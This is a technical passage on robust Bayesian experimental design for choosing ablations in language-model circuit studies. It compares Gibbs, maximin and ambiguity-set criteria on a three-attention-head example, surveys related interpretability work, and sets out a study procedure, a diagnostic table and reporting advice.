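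The best power depends on the facts the study is supposed to discover. For a single ablation of B, the power that gives the highest average gain is about 0.39, because the real flip rate is 0.3. The best power would be 1 if the real rate were 0.1, as hypothesis A predicts, and about 0.09 if it were 0.45. For an ablation of A, the best power is zero.

Overstall and colleagues list three ways to choose the weight once the data have been collected: make the prior worth a fixed fraction of the information in the data, match the spread of the posterior to that of a classical estimate, or treat the weight as another unknown with its own prior. In an example with count data, they use a version of the second, dividing the weight by the ratio of the fitted model's squared errors to those it predicts.

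A similar rule, applied to the 20 ablations of A, gives an average squared error of 0.33 for hypothesis B, which predicts 0.09. The weight is therefore 0.09/0.33, or about 0.27, and the odds for hypothesis B fall to 11 to 1. The colleague's data give a weight of 0.36 and odds of 560 to 1 for hypothesis A. Both odds are more sensible than the original ones. But each researcher needed her 20 results to calculate the weight, so neither could have used it to choose her first intervention.

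*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* notes that few methods exist for choosing the rate before any data are collected. It also notes that a wrong model calls for a low rate, but a poor prior calls for a high one so that the analyst can move away from it quickly. In the paper's regression problem, where the true coefficients were far from the prior's best guess, the more cautious update gave larger prediction errors both with a correct model and with outliers in the data. After ten experiments with a correct model, the error was 0.19 at a rate of 0.8 and 0.40 at a rate of 0.4. With outliers, the errors were 0.57 and 0.69.

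### Choosing experiments for a cautious update

A researcher who plans to update cautiously should take this into account when she chooses interventions. The two main proposals for doing this differ in where they get their simulated results.

In Gibbs optimal design, from Overstall and colleagues, the researcher simulates results from a designer model and works out which parameter values would be the target if that model were true. She then forms the Gibbs posterior from the simulated results, scores how well it identifies the target, and picks the design with the best average score. Unlike the expected generalized information gain, this method doesn't need one of the hypotheses to be correct, because a target exists even if every hypothesis is false. But the target depends on the design, so a design can score well for finding the wrong thing. For example, if she plans to ablate only A, the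 target under the real flip rates is hypothesis B, and the study counts as a success when it finds B.

The loss can greatly change the design. Overstall and colleagues used the same 16-run polynomial problem as Overstall and McGree. With a sum-of-squares loss, they estimated the learning rate from repeated runs at the same setting. The standard design has no repeats, so it could not produce a posterior. The Gibbs design again repeated settings as much as possible. Their second loss compared the polynomial with a flexible curve over the whole range of settings, and its designs spread the runs out much like standard space-filling designs. A researcher who wants her runs to cover many interventions may therefore be better off changing the loss than lowering the learning rate.

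In the count example, the standard model assumed that the variance of a count equals its mean. The Bayesian design had all its points at the extremes of the range, while the Gibbs design also had points in the interior. Overstall and colleagues conclude that an analyst loses less by avoiding a strong assumption that is true than by making one that is false. But they measured the two losses on different scales, so the comparison is informal.

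The Gibbs expected information gain, which *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* introduces, doesn't need a designer model. For each possible outcome, the researcher measures how far the Gibbs posterior would move from the prior, and then averages over outcomes:

GEIG(d) = Σ g(y | d) D( p_G(· | y, d), p(·) ), summed over outcomes *y*

Here p_G is the Gibbs posterior and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight g(y | d) is proportional to Σ p(h) exp(−w ℓ(h, y, d)), summed over hypotheses. An outcome that is suspect under the loss therefore moves beliefs less and gets less weight in the average.

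The paper's main loss, weighted score matching, is designed to limit the influence of outliers. It compares how steeply the model's log probability changes around each observation with how steeply the true log probability does. A bump-shaped function gives less weight to observations far from the expected value. An earlier rule set the bump's width from the model's uncertainty. With only a few experiments, this uncertainty shrank before the model had learned an accurate expected value, so the method treated good data as outliers. The new version narrows the bump on a fixed schedule instead.

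The researchers tested the method on four problems, each with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong noise distribution.

| Problem | Experiments per study | Learning rate | Result compared with ordinary Bayesian design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating regression coefficients | 10 | 1 | Often better with the new bump schedule, worse with the earlier rule |
| Learning how a body processes a drug | 5 | 0.2 | Worse with a correct model, often better with score matching when the model was wrong |
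| Learning a person's preferences between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | Low error in all three scenarios, using a tempered likelihood |
| Locating two sources of a signal | 30 | 0.4 | Better with outliers, no clear advantage with the wrong noise distribution |

In the drug problem, the method did worse than ordinary design when the model was correct because it learned too slowly from five experiments. When the model was wrong, tempering alone did badly, and its error grew with more data. In the last problem, the real noise was close to the assumed noise, so the ordinary method could still rely on the data.

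Part of the benefit came from the choice of experiments. When there were outliers in the drug and signal problems, choosing experiments by ordinary expected information gain (EIG) and then updating cautiously did worse than using the Gibbs criterion for both steps. Sloman and colleagues, by contrast, found that almost all of the benefit of assuming more noise came from the analysis. The advantage of the Gibbs criterion can also be slight. In the regression problem with outliers, its error was 0.480, compared with 0.489 for a simpler criterion that averages over outcomes drawn from the model without reweighting them. This gap is much smaller than the standard error of about 0.03.

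### A game against nature

In the Gibbs approach, the researcher chooses a loss and then designs the experiment based on it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead derives both the cautious update and the design criterion from a single assumption about how wrong the model might be. The paper treats design as a game between an experimenter and an opponent called nature.

The experimenter first chooses how often to use each design. Nature sees these frequencies and picks the process that generates the data, including how often each hypothesis is true and how likely each outcome is under it. The experimenter's payoff is how much the run improves her prediction of the right hypothesis, measured by log score and assuming she makes the best possible update given nature's process. She wants the frequencies that give her the highest payoff when nature picks the process that is worst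 for her.

If the worst case could be any process, the results would be unrelated to the hypotheses and every experiment would be useless. The paper therefore requires that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worst-case process and the experimenter's model, averaged over the designs she uses, be at most ρ. Because the limit applies to the average, the process can differ more from the model on informative designs, making them less informative, and match the model on uninformative ones.

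The next step turns the budget into a price. Nature now pays β for each bit by which its process differs from the model, and the paper sets α = β/(1 + β). A large budget corresponds to a low price and a small α. For each design, the payoff plus the price that nature pays then has a closed form, a quantity from information theory called Sibson's α-mutual information:

I_α(d) = α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ [ Σ p(h) p(y | h, d)^α ]^(1/α), with the outer sum over outcomes *y* and the inner sum over hypotheses *h*

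As α approaches one, this criterion becomes the EIG, and as α approaches zero, it falls to zero for every design. For α slightly below one, it is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for designs whose information gain varies a lot across outcomes. The update that performs best in the worst case is the tempered posterior with the same power α, so α determines both the design criterion and the updating rule.

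If we ablate A with α = 0.5, each of the two outcomes contributes (0.5 × √0.9 + 0.5 × √0.1)² = 0.4 to the outer sum, so the sum is 0.8. The factor in front of the logarithm is −1, so the robust gain is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, compared with an EIG of 0.53 bits.

In the worst case, the flip probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The information gain is then 0.19 bits and the penalty for the change is 0.13 bits, for a total of 0.32 bits. The real network is much further from the hypotheses than this. Moving both predictions to the real flip rate of 0.4 would incur a penalty of 0.77 bits, almost six times as large.

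The paper's experiments used two problems that allow exact calculation. In a linear regression, the real noise produced more extreme values than the model allowed for. In an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, the real counts varied more than the model assumed. With ordinary updating, the true values fell outside the stated ranges far too often. Lower powers corrected this, but some made the ranges wider than necessary.

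Better-calibrated ranges did not always mean much better estimates. In the regression, replacing ordinary updating with a power of 0.056 reduced the typical error with the best design only from 0.257 to 0.247. Choosing a good design mattered far more, since random designs with ordinary updating had an error of 0.682. In the A/B test, a power of 0.115 reduced the error with the best design from 0.106 to 0.071. A random design with the same power had an error of 0.090, which was still lower than the best design's error with ordinary updating.

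A robust design can also be lopsided. In an A/B test with 100 participants, the ordinary criterion put 41 in the first group. At powers of 0.147 and below, the robust criterion put all 100 in the second group. Its estimates were still slightly better than those from the Gibbs criterion, which put 39 in the first group at a power of 0.147. But designing for the worst case can leave part of an experiment unexplored, which is the problem with head C.

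The two papers also criticise each other's approach. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* calls the use of a Gibbs posterior ad hoc, because no optimisation problem leads to it. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* replies that the maximin approach is limited to tempered likelihoods and can't use a loss designed for a specific problem such as outliers. The drug results support this second point. But neither paper provides a way to decide how cautious to be, and the maximin paper leaves open how to adjust α as data arrive.

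### When only the prior is in doubt

In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) assume that the likelihood is right and protect only against a wrong prior. They consider every prior within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the analyst's own and look for the experiment whose lowest EIG across those priors is highest.

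Their example is a doctor with two blood tests for a condition. The first almost never misses the condition, but half of healthy patients test positive. The second is wrong about 18% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an EIG of 0.31 bits. At 30%, the first test's EIG is 0.23 bits and the second's is 0.26. At 70%, the first test's is 0.31 and the second's is 0.26. A doctor who is unsure of the 50% estimate and wants to limit the worst case should use the second test.

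The exact worst case is hard to compute in general, so Go and Isaac use an approximation. They measure how far each hypothesis's prediction is from the average prediction and average these distances under the least favourable weights. The approximation is accurate for small changes to the prior, but it can miss the effect of larger ones. Suppose the researcher allows the probability of hypothesis A to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The exact worst-case EIG of ablating A is 0.46 bits. The approximation stays at 0.53 because both hypotheses are equally far from the average prediction, so changing their weights makes no difference.

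Go and Isaac also use the approximation to correct errors from estimating EIG with too few simulations. In an A/B test, allowing a divergence of 0.1 lowered several inflated estimates, while 0.001 had almost no effect. In another problem, 0.1 was too large and changed which design looked best under one of the estimators. They doubt that an analyst can usually work out the right divergence in advance. A researcher with two hypotheses and two outcomes can calculate the EIG exactly, so she would need the method only to account for doubts about her prior.

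### The three heads under each criterion

The table compares the criteria on the example. The Gibbs criterion uses a tempered likelihood with a power of 0.5, and the maximin criterion uses α = 0.5. In the last column, the prior probability of hypothesis A ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Intervention | EIG (bits) | Gibbs EIG (bits) | Sibson's α-mutual information (bits) | Worst-case EIG over priors (bits) |
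|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Ablate B | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Ablate C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four criteria still score A and B equally and give C a score of zero. Like EIG, they also give higher scores to overconfident predictions. If the researcher sharpens her predictions for ablating A to 0.92 and 0.08, all four rank ablating A above ablating B, even though the sharper predictions are further from the truth.

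No choice of α or budget can give intervention C a positive score. The worst case is taken over a set of models that includes the experimenter's own, so the robust gain can't exceed the ordinary EIG, and an intervention with zero EIG has zero robust gain. The Gibbs criterion also gives zero, because any loss based on predictions is the same for two hypotheses that make the same prediction, so the posterior equals the prior. Even choosing the most favourable prior would give zero, because A and B make the same prediction about C whatever their weights.

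The game's payoff can't fall below zero either, because it is calculated as if the experimenter updates correctly for whatever process nature chooses. The worst nature can do is make an experiment uninformative, so the game leaves out the risk that an experiment makes her confident in a wrong hypothesis. Ablating A therefore still has a robust gain of 0.32 bits, even though on the real network it moves her towards the wrong hypothesis.

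The maximin paper chooses designs at random, with a probability that rises with the estimated robust gain, and this could send some runs to C. The paper uses random choice for a different purpose. When the gain is estimated by simulation, an optimiser tends to pick designs whose estimates are too high by luck, and choosing at random avoids this. A precision setting controls how strongly the choice favours high gains. In a ten-dimensional regression with 256 simulated samples, the method reduced the average shortfall below the best possible gain from 0.282 to 0.018. In the three-head example, with gains measured in natural units, a precision of 10 would give about 5% of the runs to C. The paper's own tests used a precision of one million, which would give C none.

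Adding a mechanism to the list works better. If the researcher includes the third mechanism, in which all three heads contribute, and gives each mechanism a probability of one third, the robust gains at α = 0.5 are 0.21 bits for ablating A, 0.22 for B and 0.10 for C. Ordinary EIG ranks them in the same order. The value of ablating C comes from the added mechanism, not from the caution.

### The errors these methods were built for

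None of these papers tested a neural network, and the errors they studied differ from a missing mechanism in ways that affect whether caution helps.

When a dataset has outliers, most of the data come from the process the model describes, and a few come from something else. Discounting the outliers works because the rest of the data support the right answer. Circuit studies have outliers, such as the extreme ratios on prompts where the full model's effect is small, and a loss that discounts extreme values would suit such data. It would not help with flips, because an unusual prompt can only produce "flip" or "no flip", like any other prompt, so its result can't be extreme.

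A wrong noise distribution is a fairly mild error. The central prediction is right and only the spread is wrong, so the posterior is too narrow but usually in the right place. This happens, for example, when a researcher has the correct circuit but underestimates how much its effect varies between prompts. Tempering is a reasonable remedy.

A wrong prior matters less as data accumulate, provided the true hypothesis is on the list. The priors that Go and Isaac consider can't give any probability to a hypothesis that the original prior rules out. If the researcher gives the third mechanism a probability of zero, every prior in their set gives it zero too.

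When the proposed circuit is wrong, the surprising results are correct and they recur. Ablating C flips about half of the answers in every batch of prompts, and those flips are the best evidence that the hypotheses are incomplete. A method built for outliers could discard that evidence. Suppose the researcher measures the fall in the logit difference when she ablates C. Both hypotheses predict almost no fall, but half of the prompts show a fall of 4. A bump of width 1 centred at zero would reduce the weight on those prompts to about 6% of its maximum.

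Tempering can also hide a failure if she uses it to check her hypotheses. Suppose she rescales the tempered likelihoods to turn them back into flip probabilities. With a power of 0.5, hypothesis B's prediction for ablating A rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The probability of 8 or more flips in 20 rises from 0.0004 to 0.10, so hypothesis B would pass. For ablating C, the shared prediction rises from 0.05 to 0.19, and the probability of 5 or more flips in 10 rises from 0.00006 to about 0.02. She should therefore temper only the update and check the hypotheses against their original predictions.

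## Planning a study on a real network

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from statistics. A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that chooses interventions on a language model by expected information gain (EIG). Such studies may exist elsewhere, but for now a researcher planning one has to combine methods that others have tested separately, often on much simpler systems.

### The nearest existing work

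*Interventions, Where and How?* is the closest in method. It keeps a sample of plausible causal graphs, estimates the EIG of setting each variable to different values, and draws a random batch of interventions, favouring those with high estimated EIG. In simulated systems of 50 variables, this recovered the true graph better than choosing variables at random. On simulated gene networks, random choice was competitive except on two networks based on the bacterium *E. coli*, where the method did clearly better.

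The paper's assumptions fit a language model badly. Its method changes one variable at a time, which would miss backup heads. The method also assumes a sparse graph. The paper's simulated systems had about one edge per variable, whereas the usual graph of GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes and about 32,000 edges, or roughly 200 per node.

*MechRL* works on GPT-2 Small itself and trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). A gradient-based score that takes little compute first reduces the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. The agent then removes edges in groups of up to 30, or all the remaining edges out of one component, until it chooses to stop. After each removal, a forward pass (one run of the network) measures the remaining circuit's faithfulness. The reward grows as the circuit shrinks, but drops steeply if faithfulness falls below a target.

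After training on 12 behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones, using about 2,500 passes for each. ACDC, the older pruning algorithm, needed between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour, but its circuits were smaller in nine of ten cases. Training the agent took about 600,000 passes. Since the agent saved an average of about 5,800 passes per behaviour, it would have to find circuits for about 100 behaviours to save as many passes as its training used.

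The agent's reward depends only on faithfulness and size, so the agent isn't rewarded for choosing an experiment that separates two explanations. The first step also creates a blind spot like head C, because the agent can never test an edge that the gradient score has discarded. The paper left out induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

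In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) studied an artificial system with 24 components whose roles were known, some of them in redundant pairs. Tomaszewski fitted a statistical model to the effects of ablating each component alone and some components in pairs, then used it to predict the effects of ablating other pairs. Increasing the number of pairs used to fit the model from 4 to 56 reduced its average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

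Tomaszewski chose those pairs at random. Tomaszewski also tried a rule that favoured pairs with similar connections, correlated activity and large individual effects, but it was no more efficient than random choice and often did worse with few runs. The rule did not use EIG or adapt to the results, so this result is not evidence against Bayesian design. The result does suggest that any new rule for choosing interventions should beat random choice before anyone relies on it.

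In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the experiments by its own judgement. Their agent writes three to five hypotheses about a component, proposes experiments, reads the results and repeats the process. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component over six published circuits. A simpler system received a fixed set of results, including patches from ten randomly chosen prompts, and explained each component in one step. The two systems did about equally well. But the underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much choosing experiments adaptively helps.

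In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using 84 small transformers with known circuits. Their agent proposes one hypothesis about a component, designs an intervention to test it, and proposes a new hypothesis if the test refutes it. The best version chose the correct role from five options for 79% of components, while always guessing the most common role would have scored 44%. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. More failures came later, from incomplete test plans, faulty code and hypotheses they never resolved. One model's code ran without errors only 52% of the time. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) similarly ties each hypothesis to concrete tests. Newer models should write better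 code, but an agent that considers one hypothesis at a time still won't look for the experiment that best distinguishes that hypothesis from its rivals.

The best evidence on how to allocate a limited number of interventions comes from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each component, all at once, but its estimates can be far off. Zhang and colleagues used some of their 256 exact patches per layer on a pilot sample spread over components with small and large estimated effects, and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. They then shifted every unmeasured estimate by the median error in the pilot sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the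 largest estimates.

Calculating the shift from the targeted patches instead of the pilot raised the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it for indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2-9B. Components with large estimated effects have atypical errors, so a correction based on them does not suit the rest. This is the best direct evidence from language models for choosing some interventions without regard to their expected importance.

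Two other lines of work resemble Bayesian design but have different purposes. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adaptively chooses which neurons to remove temporarily, but its aim is to make the network smaller. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) use mutual information, the quantity behind EIG, to decide which components belong in a circuit rather than which experiment to run.

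The most ambitious plan is Barez's January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. Its eight research questions cover every step from an expert's question to a verified edit. In one example, a doctor doubts a model's diagnosis and asks for the reason. The system turns the question into hypotheses about the model's components, tests them and explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor finds a mistake, an agent compares several ways of editing the model, predicts their side effects and applies the best one. Barez presents this as a proposal, not a finished system. Goal-directed EIG suits this plan because the plan starts from a specific question. Toth and colleagues have already used goal-directed EIG to choose interventions in simulated causal systems.

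### How a network differs from a laboratory

Bayesian design is most useful when each experiment takes a lot of time or money, but an intervention on a network often takes milliseconds. Repeating an intervention on the same prompt gives exactly the same result, so the researcher needs a new prompt or intervention for each run.

A researcher can also undo an intervention completely and try another on the same prompt. She can ablate head A and then head C on the same prompts and see exactly which answers change each time, so the comparison doesn't depend on one head getting easier prompts by chance. A medical trial has to compare different patients, because a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

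Before her first intervention, she can also read the attention patterns or use attribution patching. Both take little compute, and because neither depends on her hypotheses, they can help her find components that those hypotheses omit.

Choosing an intervention can take longer than running it when the list of hypotheses is long. *Interventions, Where and How?* reports selection times of 6 to 285 seconds, depending on the strategy, for a method that has to average over many possible graphs. Zhang and colleagues' timings imply that an exact patch of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B takes about four to seven milliseconds when a researcher runs thousands of them. At that speed, she could run more than 40,000 patches in 285 seconds, although the two papers used different hardware.

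### When to test everything

Instead of choosing interventions, researchers can run a sweep, which tests every one. Heimersheim and Nanda say researchers usually explore a network this way, patching one component at a time across the whole model, and later patch many together to confirm a circuit. The table shows how long it would take to test every set of heads in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts, assuming five milliseconds per run.

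| Heads ablated together | Number of sets | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 14,400 | 72 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 1.03 million | 86 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 48.7 million | 2.8 days |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 1.72 billion | 99 days |

For single heads, a sweep is clearly better than an adaptive study. It is quick, it includes head C, and its results don't depend on anyone's hypotheses. Sweeping pairs of heads is also manageable in a model this small, but the number of pairs grows quickly with finer components. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, or about 103 million pairs, which would take more than a year and a half to sweep at the same speed.

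An adaptive study costs less than a sweep if

(cost of choosing a run) / (cost of a run) < (runs in the sweep) / (runs in the adaptive study) − 1

If choosing each run takes one second and running it takes five milliseconds, an adaptive study saves time only if it needs less than one two-hundredth as many runs as a sweep. But a program cannot reliably score some behaviours, such as giving a misleading answer. If a person has to spend a minute judging each output, the same second of calculation saves time overall when it cuts the number of runs by about 2%. Adaptive design can also be worthwhile when the model is very large, when each run involves a long task, or when only a few suitable prompts exist. An adaptive study also has to wait for each result before choosing the next run, whereas a sweep can process many prompts in parallel. Choosing interventions in batches reduces this delay.

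A sweep of single ablations is still a good start for studying combinations of components. In one of Tomaszewski's experiments, most pairs did not interact, so adding the effects of two single ablations predicted the effect of the pair with an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the trained model. On a separate set of interacting pairs, the sum did worse than the model, with an error of 0.054 against 0.028. A researcher could use the sum as her default prediction and save the designed runs for pairs she has reason to think interact.

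She can also search combinations of components without starting from hypotheses. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program to propose sets of components that do the most damage when ablated together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. The compute needed for the search does not grow with the number of components. The search ranks components but does not explain what they do, so it is most useful for suggesting which heads her hypotheses should mention.

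### A procedure

The following steps combine the methods from earlier sections. Nobody has tested them all together, and they may interfere with each other. For example, random runs and tempering both slow learning, and together they could make an adaptive study need more runs than a sweep.

1. Fix the purpose question. It should have an answer even if every hypothesis is wrong, such as "Which head flips the most answers when ablated alone on these prompts?" Specify the prompts, the replacement value and every component that you would consider editing.

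2. Write the hypotheses. Give each a flip probability for every intervention, avoid 0 and 1, and merge any that always make the same predictions. Add a catch-all hypothesis in several versions. Before collecting data, decide how large an error matters and how often you will check for one.

3. Run a pilot spread over all the interventions, including those on which the hypotheses agree. If there are too many, sort the components by a cheap score such as attribution patching, divide them into groups and draw equally from each. Zhang and colleagues used eight groups. With a total of 256 measurements, pilots of 32 or 64 did better than a pilot of 16, and increasing the pilot to 128 brought no consistent benefit. Compare the results with every hypothesis before going further. If all the hypotheses fail, go straight to step 8.

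4. Choose the next interventions by goal-directed EIG, simulating the results with a designer model that is richer than the hypotheses. The pilot can supply one. Give each intervention its own flip rate, and use the pilot results to decide which rates are plausible.

5. Draw a fixed share of the runs at random from the target distribution. A fifth is a reasonable start, though no study has established the best share for neural networks. Label these runs so that you can also analyse them separately.

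6. Temper the update. The pilot helps here too, because it provides data for setting the power before the adaptive choices begin.

7. Check the hypotheses' original, untempered predictions at the times you planned. Look at each intervention and each type of prompt separately.

8. Stop or enlarge the hypothesis space. Stop if the answer to the purpose question is clear under every reasonable weighting of the interventions and the remaining errors are too small to matter. If the hypotheses fail, add new mechanisms and return to step 2. Test the new mechanisms on new prompts, because the old results suggested them and will probably fit them well. If the money or time runs out first, report that the question is still open.

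### The pilot on the three heads

Suppose the researcher ablates each of heads A, B and C on ten prompts, and the answer flips 4, 3 and 5 times, respectively. The ablations of A divide the odds for hypothesis A by 81, those of B multiply them by 6,561, and those of C leave them unchanged, so the final odds are 81 to 1 in favor of hypothesis A. If she looked only at the posterior, she would be almost 99% sure that A was the right head to edit.

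The next table gives the probability of a result at least as far from each hypothesis's prediction, in the direction she observed.

| Intervention | Flips in 10 runs | Probability under hypothesis A | Probability under hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.013 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0.07 | 0.00001 |
| Ablate C | 5 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

The runs on C reject both hypotheses. Each is also badly wrong about its own head, which it predicts will flip nine answers in ten. The result does not depend on the exact form of the catch-all. If she gives the catch-all a prior probability of 0.1, the odds favor it over hypothesis A by more than 200,000 to 1 in all three versions considered earlier.

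Hypothesis A predicts an average squared error of 0.08, but its actual average over the 30 runs is 0.40. Tempering with the ratio of predicted to actual error as the power, about 0.19, reduces A's lead over B from 81 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. The smaller lead is a more sensible summary of the evidence, but neither figure is a reason to edit head A.

She should therefore skip the adaptive stage and enlarge the list. Before proposing a mechanism for C, she should check that the flips still occur with a different replacement value. If they do, C belongs on the list of heads to edit.

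The pilot is too small to rank the heads. With ten runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 74% for A, 7% to 65% for B and 19% to 81% for C. If the real rates for A and C are 40% and 50%, she needs about 390 separate prompts per head for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same prompts for both could reduce this to fewer than 80 if every answer that flips without A also flips without C. Because the reduction depends on that overlap, 400 shared prompts is a safer plan. Ablating each of the three heads on every prompt takes 1,200 runs, or about six seconds at five milliseconds each, so choosing the runs by EIG would save almost no time.

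She should also sweep the other heads. In GPT-2 Small, testing all 141 of them on 60 prompts each takes 8,460 runs.

Careful design becomes useful when she asks how the heads work together. Suppose the sweep shows that on 40% of prompts, neither ablating A alone nor ablating B alone flips the answer. One new hypothesis is that these prompts depend on neither head, so ablating both would flip only about 5% of them. Another is that each head can compensate for the loss of the other, so ablating both would flip half of them. This affects her purpose question, because if the second hypothesis is right, editing only one head would often fail.

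If she gives the two hypotheses equal probability and ablates both heads on a random prompt, the EIG is only 0.03 bits, because on most prompts a single ablation already flips the answer, so the result is no evidence about whether the heads cooperate. If she instead chooses a prompt on which neither single ablation flipped the answer, the EIG is 0.21 bits. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 35 to 40 runs on random prompts but four to six on chosen ones. With chosen prompts, the conclusion would apply only to the 40% of prompts she drew from. She would also need another catch-all hypothesis and some runs on which the two new hypotheses make the same prediction.

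### Diagnosing a study that goes wrong

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the most likely one and the first remedy to try.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis has extreme odds, but its predictions fit badly | The real mechanism is not on the list | Check each intervention separately, then enlarge the list |
| The winner changes with the share of each intervention | Different interventions favour different wrong hypotheses | Report the evidence from each intervention and reweight it to match the purpose |
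| The odds keep swinging and never settle | Two hypotheses are about equally wrong | Merge them, or replace the question with one that has an answer |
| The program keeps choosing the same intervention | Its predictions are overconfident, or it always breaks ties the same way | Limit each intervention's share and add random runs |
| The program never chooses some interventions | All the hypotheses agree about them | Reserve runs for them, or use a designer model that predicts other results |
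| Many runs go to details that do not affect the decision | The criterion rewards all information equally | Use goal-directed EIG |
| No single ablation matters, but ablating a group does | Components cover for each other | Test pairs, or hold the suspected backups at their ordinary values |
| The result depends on the replacement value | The ablation disrupts other parts of the network | Repeat with activations from other prompts and report both results |
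| A hypothesis fits on average but fails on one type of prompt | The mechanism changes with the input | Write separate hypotheses for each type |

### What to report

The raw counts for every intervention are more important than the posterior, because another researcher can use them to test a mechanism that the original study did not consider or to reweight the evidence for a different purpose.

A report should also give the original predictions, the prompts, the replacement values, the rule for choosing interventions, the share chosen at random, and the power used for tempering. It should list the checks the hypotheses failed and the interventions nobody ran. If the researcher changed the list after seeing the results, the report should identify which data came before the change.

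A fair statement of the pilot's results would be: "Ablating heads A, B and C flipped 4, 3 and 5 of 10 answers. Hypothesis A fits better than hypothesis B by 81 to 1 when the interventions have equal weight, but hypothesis B fits better if head A receives more than two thirds of the runs on heads A and B. Both hypotheses fail on head C and on their own heads. We do not yet know which head is best to edit."
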